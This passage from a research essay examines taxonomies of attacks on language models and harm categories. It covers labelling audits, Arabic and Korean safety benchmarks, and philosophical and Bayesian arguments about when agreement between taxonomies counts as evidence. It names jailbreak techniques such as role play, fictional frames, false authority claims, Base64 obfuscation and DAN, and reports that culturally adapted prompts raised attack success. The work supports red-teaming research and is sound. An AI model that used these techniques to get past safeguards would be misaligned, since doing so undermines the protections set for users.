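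In a more informative audit, two human experts labelled 300 prompts and chose the same category for 72.6% of them. They agreed on 97% of the prompts about attacks with USB devices, but on only 36% of those about running code remotely and 30% of those about social engineering. When the experts agreed, the models' majority label matched theirs 71.1% of the time overall but never in the USB category. A broad harm list with one category for cyber abuse, or none, doesn't require these distinctions, so it will look more reliable.

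### Arabic and Korean lists

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) assembles an Arabic benchmark from existing datasets and maps their categories to the MLCommons hazards. Under this mapping, hate appears in all six Arabic sources, and self-harm, privacy and sexual content appear in five each. Violent crime appears in four, non-violent crime and intellectual property in two each, and weapons, sex crimes and defamation in one each. None of the six covers the sexual exploitation of children.

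These counts resemble the pattern in the table of five lists, but most of the Arabic datasets are translations or adaptations of English or Chinese ones. AraSafe is the main exception, because its makers collected prompts that people typed in Arabic through a web page. Its harmful prompts cover violence, hate, privacy and sexual content, the four harms that all five lists share. This is some of the better evidence that those categories describe what people ask for, although Abdelnasser and colleagues had to convert AraSafe's own labels to the MLCommons hazards first.

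Other sources fitted badly. Ten of the 14 categories in X-Safety, a multilingual dataset, ended up as "Others" because the dataset mixes types of harm with styles of attack, such as role play. AdvBench, an English collection, has no categories, but a safety filter had labelled some of its prompts as politically sensitive. MLCommons has no such category, so the reviewers moved these prompts to defamation, which they decided was a consistent match. They may have been right, but the finished benchmark does not show that any prompts had been labelled as political.

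Abdelnasser and colleagues left out specialized advice. The MLCommons guidelines can allow such advice if it comes with a recommendation to see a professional, and the team found that automatic filters could not judge this reliably. Defamation prompts were still scarce, so the team added 100 that they drafted with GPT-5.6 and then edited. The benchmark covers the remaining 11 hazards because the team filled the gaps, not because Arabic speakers had independently produced attacks of all 11 kinds.

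The Korean study shows more clearly that translation leaves out cultural content. Kim and colleagues adapted an English benchmark and found that only 8–10% of its queries contained anything culturally specific. Cultural details can affect whether an attack works. On that benchmark, attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with the original prompts and 38.2% with Korean prompts that included simple cultural adaptations.

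The team drew on Korean online communities and a report on 98 social issues in Korea to find local harms. One example is historical distortion, as when a model falsely attributes the May 18 Democratic Uprising, a pro-democracy movement of 1980, to North Korea. None of the category names in the other four lists suggests this harm. However, the team had an AI model generate 50 topics for each of its 11 existing categories, and human reviewers kept 533 of the 550. This method could produce Korean examples of every harm on the list, but it could not add a twelfth category.

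### Shared rules or shared harms

The lists' origins suggest that they agree because they draw on shared rules. Several teams started from the same few policies and standards, and some of the more unusual categories, such as government decisions, recur in lists that drew on similar documents. If so, self-harm and hate are on nearly every list because companies forbid them, and different rules would have produced different categories.

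But a category that comes from a company's policy or a law can still correspond to a real harm. Laws against violence exist because people recognize violence as harmful. Violence and hate also appeared in the attacks that workers made on Anthropic's models without a definition of harm, and in the prompts that Arabic speakers wrote for AraSafe. Both groups were subject to outside influence, since anyone who has used social media has some idea of what is forbidden there, but neither was working from a researcher's list of categories.

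Models' judgments of harm might offer a more neutral test. Mariaccia and colleagues asked six leading models of the time whether prompts were harmful, without giving them a taxonomy. All six flagged every CBRN prompt, and each flagged at least 93% of the prompts about physical harm and at least 96% of those about harassment and discrimination. Across the models, the rates were 70–80% for disinformation, 67–73% for government decisions, and 3–30% for expert advice.

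The models recognized the harms that recur across lists more readily than most of the others. Both views predict this, so the result does not help decide between them. The recurring harms may be more obvious, or developers may have trained their models to refuse what the same policies forbid.

Helm and colleagues measured how models respond rather than what they call harmful. Categories whose prompts were close in meaning tended to draw similar response patterns across the 79 models (correlation 0.649). But harmless prompts predicted a model's vulnerability about as well as a typical harmful category did. The team concludes that its method measures how a model responds to requests in general more than its weaknesses to particular harms. The study merged self-harm with hate speech, so it cannot show whether models treat them differently.

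The results for expert advice suggest that some harms also recur because they are easy to recognise from the wording of a prompt. A request for a nerve agent is alarming whoever sends it, while a question about the dose of a medicine is usually innocent, and its harm depends on who is asking and what the answer leaves out. Labellers and the filters trained on their labels can recognise the first kind of request much more easily, so a list made for labelling prompts will tend to keep such harms, whether or not they are the most serious.

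The evidence that categories reflect more than inherited policy is strongest for violence and hate, which appear in the lists, in the attacks by Anthropic's workers and in the prompts that Arabic speakers wrote themselves. Misinformation, by contrast, has no category of its own among AILuminate's 12 hazards, even though Anthropic's workers attempted it and rated their attempts as fairly successful compared with piracy, and annotators at Nvidia needed a place for it outside their core list.

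## What agreement between taxonomies is evidence for

Violence and hate look well supported as harm categories because very different people arrived at them. Philosophers of science call this a robustness argument. If several independent methods lead to the same category, the category is less likely to be an artefact of one method, absent from the attacks themselves.

### The robustness argument and how it fails

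The philosopher of biology Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Study the same thing by several independent methods.
2. Look for results that stay the same across the methods.
3. Find out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain the cases where the methods disagree.

People reason the same way in everyday perception. They take a table to be real because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Researchers who compare attack taxonomies usually get only as far as the second step.

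Wimsatt warns that robustness can be an illusion, and his example is group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps whole groups survive or reproduce. By 1978, biologists had published twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower selection between individuals. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which biased the models against group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them.

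The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so they were not all trying to reach the same answer. Wimsatt thinks they shared a habit of treating a group as just a collection of individuals. Taxonomies could share an error in the same way, even if no study copied another. For instance, five of the seven strategy studies sorted single texts, so all five could easily miss a technique that is spread over a conversation.

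Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, criticise the usual idea of independence. Philosophers often treat two lines of evidence as independent if they rely on different materials, theories or assumptions, but such lines sometimes share a hidden weakness. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw a structure called the mesosome inside bacteria. Most biologists now think it was an artefact of how they had prepared the samples, a step the methods had in common.

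A conclusion can still be true when all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that passes traits between certain bacteria. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might contain traces of protein. The objection was fair, even though the substance did turn out to be DNA. Likewise, an attack category may be a good one even if ten teams copied it from one paper.

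Stegenga and Menon also argue that two pieces of evidence can fail to add up in the expected way even when they come from different materials and the tests for them have nothing in common. In their invented murder case, half the suspects come from La Jolla, and the killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each among the others. Each clue on its own raises the probability that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and do not say that such cases are frequent.

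Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, goes further and sees no advantage in using diverse methods to reach the same result. One of his examples is a made-up kind of animal that includes all horses and all dogs. A genetic test, a visual inspection and an expert's opinion would all agree on whether an animal belongs to this kind, although no such kind exists. The methods agree because they share a concept. Similarly, two teams that both start with a category for "role play or pleading" could find it in every dataset they examine.

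Few defenders of robustness would claim that convergence guarantees truth, and Hudson's examples show only that it does not. Convergence could still make a conclusion more probable. In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni defend the more limited claim that using several sources of evidence controls for the likely errors of each one. On this view, it is more useful to ask which errors a second taxonomy rules out than whether it is independent in general. For example, Tensor Trust used an algorithm to form its initial groups, so a coder's expectations cannot explain them, but copying among the players still could.

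### How far researchers agree about the same material

Two taxonomies can hardly agree more closely than two competent analysts of the same text would. In *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, Armstrong and colleagues (1997) asked six researchers to identify the themes in one focus-group transcript. The six agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

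Armstrong's result comes from one transcript and six people, so it gives only a rough baseline. But it suggests that it is normal for careful researchers to find the same themes and draw the boundaries between them differently. The interview study and the contest taxonomy both include invented situations but divide them differently, roughly as one would expect from Armstrong's result. Closer agreement, such as the nearly identical names in Liu's and Yu's lists, needs an explanation.

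Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, give agreement between teams more weight. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners about how organisations come to trust software that involves generative AI, and derived eight dimensions and four types of trust. Teams in Sweden, Italy and the United States each began by coding their own interviews. They count agreement among these "three independent coding teams" as one of the stronger forms of evidence in this kind of research.

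The teams soon stopped working independently. They shared their codes, agreed on a common scheme, applied it to later interviews and settled most disagreements by discussion. Three of the four types of trust came from the Swedish team's reading of the first four interviews. All three teams also used language models to help summarise the interviews, and although researchers checked the summaries, this could have led every team towards the same themes.

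This is a reasonable way to produce a shared codebook, but it makes agreement likely whether or not the themes are the only natural ones. Sanders and Cuneo (2010) describe agreement within a coding team as partly social, depending on the team's shared knowledge, unspoken assumptions and emotions. Bosch and colleagues accept that another team might reasonably divide the same interviews differently. They expect a replication to find similar themes but not identical results, as happened in Armstrong's experiment.

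### The objection that coders need not agree

Some qualitative researchers think it is a mistake to look for agreement at all. In the Social Research Association's *Thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke, who created a method called reflexive thematic analysis, describe a researcher's subjectivity as a resource. An analyst interprets the material from a particular position and with particular knowledge, so someone else would see other things in it. From this perspective, they write, multiple independent coders and consensus on themes "simply don't make sense". They recall a reviewer who told them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias, and they object that this request applies one research tradition's standard of quality to all the others.

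The interview study illustrates their point well because one of its coders was also an interviewee. A team without such a person would probably have produced a different list, but the difference would not show that either team had done poor work.

But agreement can be useful even to researchers who do not expect it. Ryan (1999), in *Measuring the Typicality of Text*, had several coders read clinicians' accounts of their own illnesses, and used both agreement and disagreement among the coders to separate a theme's core features from its peripheral ones. In the library example, every coder might put the night watchman's play under *fictional frame* but disagree about the false head librarian, which would show where the category becomes vague. *Inter-Rater Reliability Methods in Qualitative Case Study Research* (2024) argues that discussing and reconciling such differences may improve a study's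 findings.

How far the objection applies also depends on how people use the categories. It is a convincing defence of a single interpretive study against a demand for high kappa values, but it is less convincing once a benchmark's makers use the study's categories as a checklist and tell buyers that they have covered 80% of it. The buyers need categories that other people can apply, and some reason to think that someone else would not have written a completely different checklist.

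### Similar categories where nature has no divisions

People can also converge on categories when the material has no natural divisions. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, had 1,480 people play an online game about naming shapes. The shapes came from a continuum of 1,500 gradually changing images.

In each round, two players saw the same three shapes, and one of them also saw which shape was the target. That player typed a label of at most six characters, and the other tried to pick the target. Both earned ten cents if the choice was right and lost one cent if wrong. Nobody saw the same shape twice, so any label a player reused had to apply to different shapes, which made it a category.

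The researchers ran the game with 80 pairs and with 15 groups of each of four sizes (6, 8, 24 and 50 people). In the groups, players changed partners from round to round. Each person played in only one pair or group, for at least 100 rounds.

Different pairs shared only 6% of their labels and divided the continuum in different places, while different groups of 50 shared 50% of their labels, measured by Jaccard overlap, and divided it in similar places. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute this to a few popular labels. Many players thought of "crab" or "bunny" on their own. In a large group, enough people introduced these labels for everyone else to adopt them, but a pair could easily settle on a rare one.

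To test whether the popular labels had won only because they fitted the shapes best, the team planted confederates in six more groups of 24. The confederates made up 37% of each group and used rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that others tended to call "crab". "Sumo" beat "crab" in all six groups. The groups had 58% of their labels in common, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of the same size, so the planted categories produced even more convergence than the spontaneous ones.

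The groups had no contact with one another, so they were more independent than any pair of attack taxonomies can be. They still converged on divisions that were not in the shapes. They shared a language, a stock of associations and a process that favours common words. People who attack language models share these things too, and "role play" was a familiar term long before anyone tried it on a chatbot. The spread of DAN suggests that a few prolific forum users can also have an effect like that of the confederates.

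Attack categories can still reflect real differences. A request in Base64 plainly differs from the same request in English, whereas the researchers chose shapes that had no breaks between them. But because people converge on categories both with and without natural divisions, their convergence alone cannot show whether such divisions exist.

Most taxonomies are made by a handful of coders, a number closer to the pairs in the experiment than to the groups of 50. If two small teams agree without contact, either the attacks fall into fairly clear categories or both teams took their terms from the same larger community. It is therefore as important to check where the terms came from as whether the teams had contact.

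### Putting numbers on agreement

Bayes' rule shows how much these complications weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose a category has a 50% chance of being real, meaning that it reflects a difference that existed between the attacks before anyone sorted them. Suppose also that a team has a 90% chance of listing the category if it is real and a 30% chance if it is not. Because 90% is three times 30%, each independent listing triples the odds that the category is real. After three listings, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96.

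If all three teams took the category from one source, the second and third listings add no evidence, and the odds are only 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

Stegenga and Menon specify when it is legitimate to multiply the odds in this way. The results must be independent of each other if the category is real, and also if it is not:

P(both list it | real) = P(first lists it | real) × P(second lists it | real)

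P(both list it | not real) = P(first lists it | not real) × P(second lists it | not real)

The second condition can fail even if no team has read another's work. Suppose half of all unreal categories are famous labels that each team lists 60% of the time, and no team ever lists the other half. On average, a team still lists an unreal category 30% of the time. But the chance that three teams all list an unreal category is half of 0.6³, or 0.108, four times what it was before.

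A lenient crosswalk weakens the evidence even more. If the mapper accepts loose matches, they might find a counterpart for a real category in 95% of lists and for an unreal one in 80%, so each match is hardly evidence that the category is real.

| Case | Chance of three listings if real | Chance if not real | Odds | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent teams | 0.729 | 0.027 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
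| Separate teams, famous labels | 0.729 | 0.108 | 6.75 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Three copies of one source | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Independent teams, lenient mapper | 0.857 | 0.512 | 1.7 to 1 | 0.63 |

With these numbers, three independent lists and a lenient mapper provide weaker evidence than a single list and a strict mapper. The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for attack taxonomies, so the table is useful mainly for comparing the sizes of the effects.

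#### The effective number of studies

Most studies are neither fully independent nor copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n sources are equally reliable and the errors of any two have the same correlation r. Their effective number is then

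n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight studies with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent studies (8 / 4.5). Using 1.8 instead of eight in the Bayesian example would lower the odds from 6,561 to 1 to about 7 to 1, a probability of 0.88.

Adding more studies of the same kind provides little extra evidence. Clemen and Winkler note that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. If r is the correlation between studies, the effective number of independent studies never exceeds 1/r, however many are added. When r is 0.5, that limit is 2, and the 44 schemes in the PIAtlas crosswalk would count as fewer than two independent ones. If r were 0.1, they would count as about eight. One new study with its own attackers, coders and vocabulary could therefore add more evidence than dozens more lists from the same literature.

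The formula was made for numerical estimates, such as forecasts, and there is no agreed way to calculate r for two lists of categories. The formula is still a reason to distrust large counts of agreeing taxonomies, but it can't correct those counts precisely.

### What disagreement can mean

The same arithmetic applies when a team omits a category. Suppose two independent teams list a category and a third does not. With the first set of chances, a team leaves out a real category 10% of the time and an unreal one 70% of the time, so the omission divides the odds by seven. The probability that the category is real falls from 0.90 to 0.56.

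That large drop is justified only if the third team could have found the category. The HackAPrompt contest gave its entrants little reason to use persuasion. If a taxonomy of such a contest would omit persuasion 80% of the time when the category is real and 90% of the time when it is not, the omission lowers the probability that the category is real only from 0.90 to 0.89.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that robustness is worse than useless when the evidence conflicts, because there is no coherent way to combine different kinds of evidence. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies with examples from clinical research in which robustness still helps guide the methods. Wimsatt's fourth step suggests how it could also guide work on taxonomies. If two instruments measure the same thing but give different readings, the difference contains information about the instruments. Wimsatt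 adds that researchers can trace a difference to its source only as far as they already understand the object and the instruments.

A disagreement between taxonomies doesn't count against a category if it comes from differences in data, purpose, or how finely the categories are divided. Different data would explain why the contest's taxonomy doesn't include persuasion, and a different purpose explains why the MLCommons taxonomy leaves most of it out. Most of the disagreements between the two experts in Iyer's study were only about how finely to divide the categories.

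If these explanations fail, the next one to consider is error. For example, Tensor Trust has a separate strategy for the talking door because its algorithm classified a popular phrase as a strategy. This disagreement with the other taxonomies is informative because the method is simple enough that readers can see where the error came from. Readers can seldom trace an odd category so easily when a team of human coders produced it.

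### Recognisable, distinct, common or tied to a weakness

So far, "real" has meant only that a category reflects some difference between attacks. People who cite convergence often mean something more specific: that the category is easy to recognise, that it is distinct from similar categories, that its attacks are common, or that they exploit a particular weakness in the model. A category can have any of these properties without the others.

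Hudson recommends using different methods to establish different properties of a thing, rather than using them all to establish the same property. For example, a sweet taste, whitish flesh and a crunchy texture, each detected by a different sense, together suggest an apple. This approach works well for attack categories because no single method can establish all four properties, and one can accept it without sharing Hudson's low opinion of convergence.

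Convergence is fairly good evidence that a category is recognisable, since several teams noticed it, though giving the definition to new coders is a more direct test. But recognisability is not worth much by itself, since anyone could learn to recognise Hudson's category of animals that are either horses or dogs.

Comparing lists of categories cannot show that the categories are distinct. Wimsatt draws on a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who wanted psychological tests to pass two checks. Different ways of measuring the same trait should agree, which they called convergent validity, and measurements of different traits should not agree closely (discriminant validity). A questionnaire that gives cheerful people high scores for everything could pass the first check but would fail the second. Crosswalks mostly perform the first check. For the second, two teams could sort the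 same new attacks, and both codebooks would have to place fictional frames and false authority in separate categories.

A category's presence in many taxonomies also doesn't mean that the attacks are common. Odd tokens, for example, appear in three of the strategy taxonomies, although the contest paper calls the attack theoretical. Researchers may list an attack because it is curious or because a well-known post described it. Measuring how common an attack is requires counting attacks in a defined population, and the result can depend heavily on the population, as it did for obfuscation in the benchmarks and LLMail-Inject.

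Agreement between taxonomies is weakest as evidence about the model. Every taxonomy here records how people describe attacks, and people could agree on a description that matches nothing inside the model. An experimenter could make the same request with and without a fictional frame and measure how often several models comply. If the frame raises compliance, it might still work for the same reason as a false claim of authority. To find out, the experimenter could train a model to refuse forbidden requests inside stories and then test it with false claims of authority. If the training stopped both kinds of attack, the two categories might share one weakness, even if many taxonomies list them separately. If it stopped only the attacks that use stories, that would be evidence for the distinction that does not depend on how anyone sorted the attacks.
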